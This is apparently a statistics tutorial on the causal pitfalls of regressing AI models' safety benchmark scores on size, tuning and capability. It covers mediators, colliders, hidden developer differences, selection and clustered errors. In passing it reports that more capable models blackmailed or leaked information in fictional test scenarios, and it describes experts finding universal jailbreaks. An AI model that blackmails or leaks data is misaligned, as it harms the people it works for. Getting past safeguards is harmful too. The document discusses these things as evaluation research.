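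The direct effect may also vary from model to model. Suppose tuning works better on larger models, so that the equation for $Y$ has an extra term, $-2SP$. The direct effect of size is then $3 - 2P$, which is +3 at average tuning but −1 for models tuned two standard deviations more than average. Likewise, once Westreich and Greenland add interaction terms to their stroke regression, its smoking coefficient is a direct effect only for people of the reference age who don't have HIV.

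### How closely safety scores track capability

Analysts often want to hold general capability fixed as well, because many safety tests partly measure it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this overlap. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

Each model's capability score was a weighted sum of its scores on a dozen benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The benchmarks were first put on the same scale, and the weights were then chosen to make the sum vary as much as possible across the 26 chat models. This sum, known as the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variance, so a single number described much of how the models differed.

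Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with all safety scores oriented so that higher meant safer. They did the same for training compute. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the units of text a model processes).

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
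|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

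For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability and compute. Some results are less certain, such as the one for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that tests for power-seeking and unethical behavior. The preprint and the conference version report MACHIAVELLI correlations of nearly the same size but opposite signs.

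The conference version also analyzed base models, which have not yet had chat or instruction tuning. Ren and colleagues found that more capable base models were less safe in all six categories of direct harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.54. Among chat models, the correlations ran from −0.37 to 0.24. We would expect a difference in this direction from the invented example, because more capable base models have no extra tuning to offset their greater ability to do harm.

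The pattern did not hold everywhere. On one test of willingness to help with cyberattacks, the correlation rose from −0.25 among base models to 0.55 among chat models, but on a test of insecure code it fell from −0.43 to −0.90. These correlations also come from different sets of models, so they do not measure the effect of tuning.

Later studies broadly confirm that the relationship between safety and capability scores depends on the test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and kept 48 for the analysis. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly correlated with rankings on capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later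 ones.

Comparing models from the same developer can give yet another result. According to *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the harm score, where higher is safer, by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised both scores, by 0.61 and 0.11 respectively. These differences resemble the total effect for a developer that scales up and tunes as usual, although the developers may have changed much else between models.

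Capability can affect safety even when the two are weakly correlated, because opposing effects can cancel out. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and infers that making models more capable does not in itself make them safer. That may be true, but opposing effects could also produce the weak correlation. In the invented example, if developers added 0.3 standard deviations of tuning for each standard deviation of size, the total effect of size would be zero, while its direct effect would still be +3.

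### What holding capability fixed removes

An analyst who has seen such correlations might add a capability score to a cross-model regression so that the other coefficients describe safety rather than capability. This works well for some purposes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked in *Safety, or Just Capability?* whether safety tests for AI agents contain information that ordinary knowledge tests do not. They combined scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into one measure of capability and adjusted for it. Models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

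Wang and colleagues studied what the tests measure, and they say of their comparison of developers that "none of this is causal." Their raw correlations also varied with which models were in the dataset. Across 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though the uncertainty was too large to establish that the relationship had changed.

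The same adjustment for capability causes trouble when the exposure is size, training data or compute. Developers add parameters, text and compute largely to make models more capable, and capability affects the violation rate. It may lower the rate by helping a model recognize disguised harmful requests, or raise it by helping the model carry them out. Either way, capability is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it. The size coefficient then compares models of different sizes but equal capability, which is of little use to a developer whose larger model will be more capable.

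Benchmarks measure capability imperfectly, so the adjustment removes only some of this part. Take another invented case, in which size affects the violation rate only through capability. One standard deviation of size adds 0.9 standard deviations of capability, and each of those adds 5 points to the violation rate. The total effect of size is 4.5 points and the direct effect is zero. If the capability score has a correlation of 0.9 with true capability, a formula from Cinelli and colleagues gives the size coefficient after adjustment:

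$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^2}{1 - (0.9^2 \times 0.9^2)} \approx 2.5$$

The result matches neither effect. An analyst who believed the regression had fully accounted for capability would conclude that size also raises the violation rate in some other way.

Matching models on capability also creates unusual pairs. In the data from Ren and colleagues, Falcon 40B Instruct had a capability score of 0.54, and Mistral 7B Instruct had 0.72. The smaller model presumably scored higher because it had better data or training methods. Capability is a collider here, because model size, data and training methods all influence it. If data and training methods also affect how often a model commits violations, the size coefficient will include their effect.

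Whether an analyst should adjust for capability when estimating the effect of preference tuning depends on whether capability was measured before or after tuning. A developer may tune a base model more heavily because it is capable, so the base model's capability can be a confounder that the analyst should adjust for. But tuning can also change how well a model answers test questions. The released model's capability score is then partly an effect of tuning, and adjusting for it may remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

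### When the direct effect is the one wanted

A defender of these adjustments could reply that the direct effect is often more useful. The developer with no tuning budget left needs it, and it can stay valid when tuning practices change. Someone evaluating a new safety method may also want to know whether it does more than raise general capability. Ren and colleagues argue that safety research should look for this kind of improvement, but they would rather use benchmarks designed to be independent of capability than adjust for it.

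These are good reasons to estimate a direct effect, but doing so requires more assumptions. Westreich and Greenland state that the analyst must adjust for all confounders of the exposure and the outcome, and for all confounders of the mediator and the outcome. In the tuning example, this requires that no unrecorded variable affects both size and violation rate, or both tuning and violation rate.

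Estimating the total effect does not require the second of these assumptions. Suppose some developers have strong safety teams, which tune models more and also filter more harmful text out of the training data, and the strength of these teams is unrelated to model size. The regression on size alone still gives the correct total effect. In the regression on both covariates, tuning is a collider, like smoking in the second stroke diagram, and holding it fixed makes size look more harmful than it is.

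A common cause of size and tuning, such as the developer's budget, would confound the total effect of size. The regression on both covariates would block the path from budget through tuning to the score by holding tuning fixed. An analyst with incomplete data might therefore be able to estimate one effect, both or neither, depending on which common causes are missing.

A direct effect also has to describe something that could happen. A developer can give two models of different sizes the same tuning but can't directly set their capability. To match the two on capability, the developer would have to hold the larger model back by training it on less text, using worse data or stopping early. Each method could lead to a different violation rate, so "the effect of size at fixed capability" is not well defined until the analyst says how capability would be held fixed.

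Changing the outcome measure can answer part of the question without such an adjustment. Tang and colleagues separately count safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful, so that nobody mistakes inability for caution. They also calculate safe actions as a share of all relevant actions, which is 66.7% for AutoGLM 9B, 20.2% for GELab-Zero 4B and 85.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This share describes each model's choices when it managed to act. It does not predict how a more capable AutoGLM would behave, because that model would also act at moments that are too difficult for the current one, and its choices there might be worse.

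## Hidden differences between developers

The regression on size and tuning gave correct direct effects in the invented example because no hidden variable influenced both the violation rate and either size or tuning. Real developers also differ in budgets, staff, data and working habits, which few datasets record. Omitting such a difference biases some coefficients more than others, so one may be correct while another in the same table has the wrong sign.

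### The omitted-variable formula

Let $U$ be a hidden variable, in standard deviations from its average. If size and tuning stay the same, one more unit of $U$ changes the violation rate by $\gamma$ percentage points:

$$Y = 3\,S - 10\,P + \gamma\,U + \varepsilon_Y$$

The analyst has no data on $U$, but size and tuning may partly predict it. It can therefore be split into a predictable part and a remainder $R$ that is uncorrelated with both covariates:

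$$U = \delta_S\,S + \delta_P\,P + R$$

Here $\delta_S$ and $\delta_P$ are the coefficients that a regression of $U$ on size and tuning would give if someone had recorded $U$. Putting this expression into the equation for $Y$ gives

$$Y = (3 + \gamma\,\delta_S)\,S + (-10 + \gamma\,\delta_P)\,P + (\gamma R + \varepsilon_Y)$$

The last bracket is uncorrelated with size and tuning, so it acts as ordinary noise, and the first two brackets are the coefficients that the analyst will see. The error in each is

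$$\text{bias} = \gamma \times \delta$$

The bias in a covariate's coefficient is the hidden variable's effect on the outcome, $\gamma$, times the covariate's coefficient in a regression of the hidden variable on the included covariates, $\delta$. The effect $\gamma$ is the same for every row of the table, but each covariate has its own $\delta$.

*On the Role of the Zero Conditional Mean Assumption for Causal Inference* (Crudu, Knaus and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula and tests it on simulated wages. In the simulation, a year of education raises the wage by 100 and a unit of ability raises it by 1,000. People with one more year of education have 0.25 units more ability on average. A regression that omits ability therefore gives a coefficient of 100 + (1,000 × 0.25) = 350 on education.

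In that regression, the covariance between education and the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) centered on zero whether or not the regression included ability. Least squares, the usual method of fitting a regression, always makes the residuals uncorrelated with the covariates. An analyst who checks for a correlation between the residuals and preference tuning will therefore find none, however badly a hidden cause has biased the tuning coefficient.

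### Case A: hidden resources

Suppose $U$ is a developer's resources. Richer developers train larger models, and they also pay for safety work other than preference tuning, such as hiring people to attack the model and fix what they find. With the variances of $S$, $P$ and $U$ all set to 1, the equations are

$$S = 0.6\,U + \varepsilon_S, \qquad P = 0.5\,S + \varepsilon_P, \qquad Y = 3\,S - 10\,P - 15\,U + \varepsilon_Y$$

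Resources affect tuning only through size. Once the analyst knows a model's size, its tuning gives no further information about how rich the developer is, so $\delta_P$ is 0 and $\delta_S$ is 0.6. The regression on both covariates then gives

$$\text{tuning: } -10 + (-15 \times 0) = -10$$

$$\text{size: } 3 + (-15 \times 0.6) = -6$$

The tuning coefficient is correct, so an analyst whose primary exposure was tuning has an unbiased estimate of its effect without any data on resources. The size coefficient from the same regression, −6, is wrong whether it is read as the direct effect of size (+3) or the total effect (−2). A developer who trusted it and had no tuning budget left would expect a larger model to commit fewer violations, but the larger model would commit more.

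A reader who trusted the size coefficient because the tuning coefficient is correct would be committing the Table 2 fallacy in the strict sense. The arrows match a diagram in DAGitty's teaching notes. They also match the second stroke diagram if age is removed, size replaces smoking, and tuning replaces HIV.

Leaving tuning out of the regression no longer gives the correct total effect of size, as it did when there was no hidden cause. The size coefficient becomes −2 + (−15 × 0.6) = −11. No regression on the recorded columns gives the direct or the total effect of size.

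### Case B: hidden attention to safety

Now let $U$ be the developer's attention to safety, and suppose it has nothing to do with model size. Developers who pay more attention tune their models more and also take other precautions, such as filtering the training data:

$$P = 0.5\,S + 0.6\,U + \varepsilon_P, \qquad Y = 3\,S - 10\,P - 8\,U + \varepsilon_Y$$

Heavily tuned models tend to come from attentive developers, so $\delta_P$ is positive. It is less obvious that $\delta_S$ is negative. Larger models usually get more tuning, so a large model with only average tuning has had less than is normal for its size, which suggests an inattentive developer. The formula for a coefficient adjusted for one other covariate gives

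$$\delta_S = \frac{0 - (0.5 \times 0.6)}{1 - 0.5^2} = -0.4, \qquad \delta_P = \frac{0.6 - (0.5 \times 0)}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

and the regression on both covariates then gives

$$\text{size: } 3 + (-8 \times -0.4) = +6.2$$

$$\text{tuning: } -10 + (-8 \times 0.8) = -16.4$$

Tuning looks 64% more effective than it is because its coefficient includes some of the benefit of the other precautions. The direct effect of size looks more than twice as harmful as it is, even though nothing confounds size, because tuning is a collider between size and attention to safety, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. Cinelli and colleagues' formula for the bias in this diagram gives the same error of 3.2 points.

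Regressing on size alone gives the correct total effect of −2 in case B, because attention to safety is unrelated to size and only adds noise.

| Coefficient | True effect | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, with size in the regression | −10 | −10 | −16.4 |
| Size, with tuning in the regression | +3 (direct) | −6 | +6.2 |
| Size, with tuning left out | −2 (total) | −11 | −2 |

### One regression table, several possible diagrams

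An analyst who knew which case applied would know which coefficients to discard, but the regression can't show which case applies. For example, at least three sets of causes would produce coefficients of exactly −6 for size and −10 for tuning.

| What produced the data | Direct effect of size | Total effect of size | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause | −6 | −11 | −10 |
| Hidden resources (case A) | +3 | −2 | −10 |
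| Hidden attention to safety (the arrows of case B, with different effects of size and tuning) | −9.2 | −11 | −3.6 |

A regression on size alone gives −11 in all three situations, so it doesn't distinguish them either. If all the variables are normally distributed and the noise in $Y$ has the right variance, the recorded data have the same distribution in all three, so testing more models would not help an analyst tell which situation holds.

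A developer would get conflicting advice from the three rows. Training a larger model with unchanged tuning lowers the violation rate in two rows and raises it in the third. An extra standard deviation of tuning lowers the rate by 10 points or 3.6 points, depending on the row.

König and colleagues discuss this problem under the name exchangeability. Tuned and untuned models are exchangeable if the two groups would have scored the same on average had developers treated them the same way. Nobody can check this from observational data. Analysts can relax the assumption by adjusting for confounders, but only for those that someone has recorded. König and colleagues write that researchers who compare existing models have largely ignored the issue, and that causal inference methods have had "surprisingly little application" in this field.

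An analyst therefore has to choose the diagram using knowledge from outside the regression, such as how companies decide how much to tune their models. When that knowledge is insufficient, the analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result.

### What the missing columns might contain

There is some evidence that developers' attention to safety matters as much as case B supposes. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attack models to test their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works for many different harmful requests, and tried it on requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for the other.

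AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. General capability, measured by a science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A regression across models that includes only size, date and tuning would omit what AISI considers the main cause of safeguard strength.

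Developers put some of their safety effort into staff who look for jailbreaks and fix them quickly, and some into separate monitoring models that block harmful answers before the user sees them. If an analyst tests a system with such a monitor, the score depends on both the monitor and the model, but the covariates describe only how developers built the model.

Developers may also differ in how they filter training data. AISI mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning harmful capabilities, though it is still unclear how precisely this works. Companies that filter carefully may well tune carefully too. If so, the tuning coefficient would include part of the effect of filtering.

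Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, could bias the tuning coefficient the other way. Suppose a small company does no preference tuning but distills from a cautious model and copies its refusals. The dataset will list the small company's model as untuned, and its low violation rate will make tuning look less useful. Distillation also breaks the assumption that the treatment of one model doesn't change the outcome of another, which König and colleagues call no interference. If the maker of the cautious model had tuned it less, the small company's model would probably be less safe.

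Analysts could add many of these columns if developers published the information, but developers have been publishing less of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40, compared with 58 a year earlier, although the indicators and the list of companies had also changed. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

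Comparing models from the same developer would remove some hidden differences, even if no one has measured them. If $U$ were a fixed trait of each developer, a regression with a separate baseline for each developer would give +3 for size and −10 for tuning in both case A and case B. But companies hire safety staff, change their data and grow richer between releases, so $U$ may vary within a developer too. The comparison also requires developers who have tuned some of their models more than others of the same size.

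### Calendar time

Many of these practices change together over the years. A newer model may have cleaner data, better tuning methods and protection against more of the known jailbreaks. Including release date in the regression adjusts for the average trend, but not for differences between developers in the same year.

Such differences can bias even the coefficient for the date. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly training algorithms improve, using a regression across language models. Their outcome was the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and their covariates were parameter count, amount of training data and year. They assumed that algorithms improve smoothly with the calendar and that every lab has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, calls this hard to believe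 and adds a hidden variable for how good a lab's algorithms are for their year. Leaving parameter count aside for simplicity, the equation becomes

$$\ln(\text{loss}) = \text{constant} - \beta \ln(\text{data}) - \beta_{\text{year}}\,\text{year} - \beta\,U$$

Labs can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data to use, so $U$ is probably correlated with the amount of data. $U$ is unrelated to the year by construction, but the year coefficient is still biased, for the same reason as the size coefficient in case B. Datasets have grown over time, so the amount of data depends on both the year and the lab's algorithms, and holding it fixed makes the year and the algorithms correlated.

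In experiments that keep the algorithms constant, $\beta$ is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so if 0.37 is correct, dividing by 0.04 overstates progress about ninefold. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, because the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

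The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Labs with the best algorithms may have the best data teams and so the largest datasets, or they may be far enough ahead not to need more data. Whitfill simulated both possibilities using the real dataset sizes and years, with true progress set at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between hidden quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much the labs' algorithms are assumed to differ.

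### Removing one hidden difference by experiment

Researchers can sometimes remove a hidden difference by changing the models themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this for 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The newest of these models are from mid-2024, so the results are out of date, but the method is still instructive.

The researchers first regressed test scores on training compute and on whether developers had trained the model after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Better architectures might explain these gains, and so might a change in training data. Around that time, developers had begun to train on material resembling test questions, to an extent that outsiders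 could not measure.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from chance.

Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had just practiced more. Giving the practice only to older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the original gaps. The researchers also rewrote two other tests, on which newer and older models had scored about the same, in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Gaps of 12.0 and 11.4 points appeared, although the tests still covered the same material.

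The hidden difference had also distorted comparisons between developers. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had similar scores at equal compute.

In the researchers' causal diagram, practice is a mediator between a model's training date and its score. An analyst who compared models that happened to have had equal practice could run into the collider problem of case B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this by setting the amount of practice themselves. Their approach works only if the extra training was enough to make earlier practice irrelevant, and if practice added at the end has the same effect as practice mixed into the original training.

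König and colleagues call the strategy powerful but warn that it changes the research question. The adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts to the test after extra training, which is not quite the same as how capable its original training made it. This objection would be even stronger for safety. If someone gave every open-weight model the same preference tuning before measuring violation rates, the results would no longer describe the models people use.

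### Effects that differ between families

Even without any hidden causes, pooling developers could give a coefficient that is wrong for all of them. Suppose extra tuning lowers the violation rate by 18 points in one family and by 2 in another, because the second family's training data contain far more harmful text. A regression on equal numbers of similarly varied models from both families gives a tuning coefficient of −10. König and colleagues write such an average as

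$$\bar{\tau} = E_{\psi \sim \Pi}\big[\tau(\psi)\big]$$

where $\tau(\psi)$ is the effect of the change on training recipe $\psi$, and $\Pi$ is the mix of recipes in the dataset. The average equals the effect for a particular developer only if the effect is the same for every recipe or that developer happens to be typical. It also changes when the analyst adds or drops a family, even if the effect within each family stays the same.

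There is evidence that such effects vary when the outcome is capability. König and colleagues cite work showing that the benefit of more parameters or more text depends on what the training data contain. In other work, the best choice of training data changed when researchers altered other training settings. An analyst could estimate a separate tuning effect for each model family, but this requires several models per family with different amounts of tuning. Pooling families makes the estimate more precise but less relevant to any one developer.

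### Which models enter the sample

A cross-model regression can include only models that a developer released, and usually only those with enough documentation to supply the variables. If release or documentation depends on safety, or on its causes, the coefficients can be biased even when the analyst has recorded every confounder.

If three small models have violation rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, and three large ones have rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, the large models average 20 points less. If companies withhold any model with a rate above 60%, the small model at 80% is left out, the remaining two average 50%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. Cinelli and colleagues show that selection that depends only on the outcome generally biases an estimated effect, but can't create one where there is none.

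In their historical example, men's heights in 19th-century Britain and the United States seemed to fall while childhood nutrition improved. Some researchers had used military records. Taller men may have had better civilian jobs to choose from, so the army recruited more of the shorter ones.

Developers also choose which results to publish. König and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who showed that some labs test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. If chance alone gives a violation rate a standard deviation of 3 points, a lab that publishes the lowest of five results will report a rate about 3.5 points too low on average. If large companies do this more often than small ones, model size will appear to improve safety.

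Documentation is just as selective. Wan and colleagues gave the open-weight developers IBM and AI21 Labs an average score of 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential, averaged only 30. An analyst who keeps only fully documented models may therefore exclude many of the most widely used ones.

This can bias even the regression on size alone, which gave the correct total effect of −2 in case B. Suppose half the models are one standard deviation above the average size and half are one below, and that attention to safety is split in the same way, independently of size. Across all models, large ones have violation rates 4 points lower than small ones. Suppose also that every developer documents its small models, but only attentive developers document their large ones. In the documented sample, all the large models come from attentive developers, compared with half of the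 small ones, and the gap grows to 18 points. The size coefficient becomes −9, although size and attention to safety are unrelated among all the models built.

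## Small samples, overlapping measures and vague training labels

Even if an analyst has the right causal diagram and data on every confounder, a dataset of forty models, ten from each of four developers, may contain much less information than forty unrelated models would.

### Related models

Models in a family share training data, code and staff. If one of them has a lower violation rate than its covariates predict, the others probably do too. Statisticians call such groups clusters. In *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, Cameron and Miller (2015) warn that when errors are correlated within clusters, the usual standard errors can make results look far more precise than they are. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a coefficient.)

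Francis Galton raised the same problem in 1889 about comparisons of human societies, which share customs because they share a history. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), anthropologists, biologists and linguists first responded by trying to sample unrelated cases. Here that would mean keeping one model per developer, which would leave four data points.

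For a covariate that is the same for every model in a family, such as the developer's home country, clustering multiplies the variance of the coefficient by about

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of models per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two models in the same family. With ten models per family and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The forty models then carry about as much information as seven unrelated ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times the usual one.

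Clustering usually matters less for the coefficient on size, because size varies within families. The factor becomes $1 + (m-1)\rho_x\rho$, where $\rho_x$ is the correlation between the sizes of two models in the same family. If $\rho_x$ is 0.2, the factor is 1.9. If every developer releases the same range of sizes, the factor falls to 0.5. The usual standard error is then too large, because it includes differences between families as noise even though they don't affect the comparison of sizes.

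### How similar related models are

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained 20 variants of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, varying the training text, the number of adjustable parameters, the length of training and the random seed. Every variant answered the same 15,361 questions from MMLU and the math test GSM8K. For each of the 190 pairs of variants, they calculated the correlation between the two patterns of right and wrong answers. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, with a median of 0.90.

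Some of that similarity arises because certain questions are easy for any model. Yang and Chen also estimated how strongly two variants' average scores on the two tests would correlate if the tests had contained different questions. The median correlation between variants was 0.56, while the variants' correlations with two models from other organizations averaged 0.37 and 0.21. The median was 0.81 in a second family of ten variants of the same base model trained with DPO. Yang and Chen's explanation is that preference tuning changed the model very little.

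An analyst can't put these figures into the formula above, because $\rho$ there concerns the variation that the covariates leave unexplained. The figures also come from tests of capability rather than safety. Still, counting 20 such variants as 20 independent observations would be hard to defend.

Treating each developer as a cluster also assumes that models from different developers have unrelated errors. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. The study covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Pairs of models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither.

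In a second dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. An analyst who put them in separate clusters might be counting nearly the same model twice.

### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors allow for correlation within families without changing the coefficients. With one covariate $x$, measured from its average, and residuals $\hat u$, the squared standard error is

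$$\text{SE}^2 = c \times \frac{\sum_{\text{families}} \left(\sum_{\text{models in family}} x\,\hat u\right)^2}{\left(\sum x^2\right)^2}$$

where $c$ is a correction for small samples. The formula adds up the products $x\,\hat u$ within each family before squaring. If the products in a family mostly have the same sign, the family's sum is large, and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel.

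The method needs many families. *Inference for clustered data* (2018) notes that the formula becomes accurate as the number of clusters grows, and that adding observations alone is not enough. With few clusters, confidence intervals tend to be too narrow and tests give significant results too often. Cameron and Miller (2022) call this the "few clusters" problem in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. A common remedy is to widen the intervals. With four families, a 95% interval would extend 3.18 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of about 2, and even that may be too narrow.

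Some safety researchers already report this limit. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of safety across languages in models that use software tools, includes a regression on 174,928 responses from only 27 models. The researchers therefore clustered by model and described their confidence intervals as approximate. The odds of a violation were 11.5 times as high under a neutral prompt as under an ethical one, with an interval from 6.5 to 20.1, so the approximation doesn't matter much for that result. The researchers could try both prompts on every model, but nobody can observe one released model at two sizes.

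### Family baselines

Another approach is to give each family its own baseline in the regression. For model $i$ in family $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,S_{ij} + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the logarithm of size and $u_j$ is the family's baseline, or random intercept. The regression assumes that the baselines are random draws from a normal distribution and that they are uncorrelated with size. The second assumption fails if the developers with the safest models also build the largest ones, as in the earlier case of hidden resources.

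Four more invented models show what can go wrong.

| Model | Family | Parameters | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 billion | 70% |
| F | 1 | 10 billion | 75% |
| G | 2 | 10 billion | 40% |
| H | 2 | 100 billion | 45% |

In each family, the larger model is ten times the size of the smaller one and has a violation rate 5 points higher. Family 2's models are on average ten times larger than family 1's, but their rates are 30 points lower. A regression that ignores family combines the two patterns and estimates that the violation rate falls by 12.5 points for each tenfold increase in size.

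A regression with random intercepts gives an estimate between −12.5 and +5. The more the baselines appear to vary relative to the noise, the closer the estimate is to +5. If they appear not to vary at all, as Nakao and Takemoto found for 45 open-weight models in only four families, the estimate is the same as if the analyst had ignored families.

The analyst can instead estimate the two slopes separately by splitting size into the family's average, $\bar S_j$, and each model's difference from that average:

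$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(S_{ij} - \bar S_j) + \beta_B\,\bar S_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

In the example, $\beta_W$ is +5 and $\beta_B$ is −30. This wide gap suggests that the baselines are correlated with size, so a single size coefficient would be misleading. Fixed differences between developers can bias the between-family slope, which here also rests on just two data points. They can't bias the within-family slope, but it can still be wrong if, for example, each developer filters the training data more carefully for its larger models. If a covariate never changes within a family, only its between-family slope can be estimated.

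Accuracy may also rise with parameter count faster in some model families than in others. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of model knowledge in many languages, therefore gives each family its own baseline and its own slope for parameter count.

### Covariates that move together

Newer models tend to be larger and to have more training text and compute. The more closely a covariate follows the others, the less information the data contain about its own coefficient. The variance of the coefficient on covariate $j$, if the errors are independent, is

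$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,s_j^2} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, $n$ is the number of models, $s_j^2$ is the variance of the covariate, and $R_j^2$ is the share of that variance that the other covariates can predict. The last fraction is the variance inflation factor.

Suppose size and release date are the only covariates and have a correlation of 0.9. Then $R^2$ is 0.81 and the variance inflation factor is 1/0.19, or 5.3. The standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be if size and date were uncorrelated. An estimate of −10 ± 6 points would become −10 ± 14, so the analyst could no longer tell whether larger models have lower violation rates. Restoring the original precision would take about 210 models instead of 40.

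The data are much more informative about size and date together than about each separately. When both are measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the sum of their coefficients is about 0.7 times what it would be if size and date were uncorrelated. The difference between the coefficients is over three times less precise.

The analyst can estimate fairly well how violation rates change as models become both larger and newer, but can't tell how much of the change comes from size. Dropping date from the regression would make the size coefficient look precise, but would bias it if date is a confounder.

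Compute overlaps with size even more closely. Ren and colleagues estimated it as six times parameters times training tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of size and tokens, plus a constant. A regression that includes all three has no unique solution, because any two of them determine the third. With only two of them, the size coefficient depends on which other one the analyst includes. Suppose that

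$$Y = -4\,\log_{10}(\text{size}) - 6\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Replacing tokens with compute gives, apart from a constant,

$$Y = 2\,\log_{10}(\text{size}) - 6\,\log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

Both equations make identical predictions, but the size coefficient changes from −4 to +2. The −4 applies to a larger model trained on the same amount of text. The +2 applies when compute is the same, so a model ten times larger must have had a tenth of the text.

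### The mutual adjustment fallacy

Several covariates may also measure the same underlying thing. Researchers on health inequality often put education, occupation and income into one regression, although all three partly measure a person's general social and economic standing. In *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, Green and Popham (2019) describe an error this can cause. If a reader takes each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to that measure, no coefficient represents what the measures share, so the reader has unknowingly assumed that general standing has no effect on health.

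They treat this as a case of the Table 2 fallacy but call it the mutual adjustment fallacy, because the mistake can occur in any table. Their example uses a survey of 1,248 35-year-olds in the west of Scotland, 5.9% of whom reported poor health. The figures are odds ratios for poor health. For the last column, they assume that education affects occupation, that both affect income, and that there are no hidden confounders.

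| Measure | Unadjusted | Mutually adjusted | Total effect under the assumed diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low education | 2.43 | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| Manual occupation | 2.79 | 1.99 | 2.33 |
| Low income | 2.48 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

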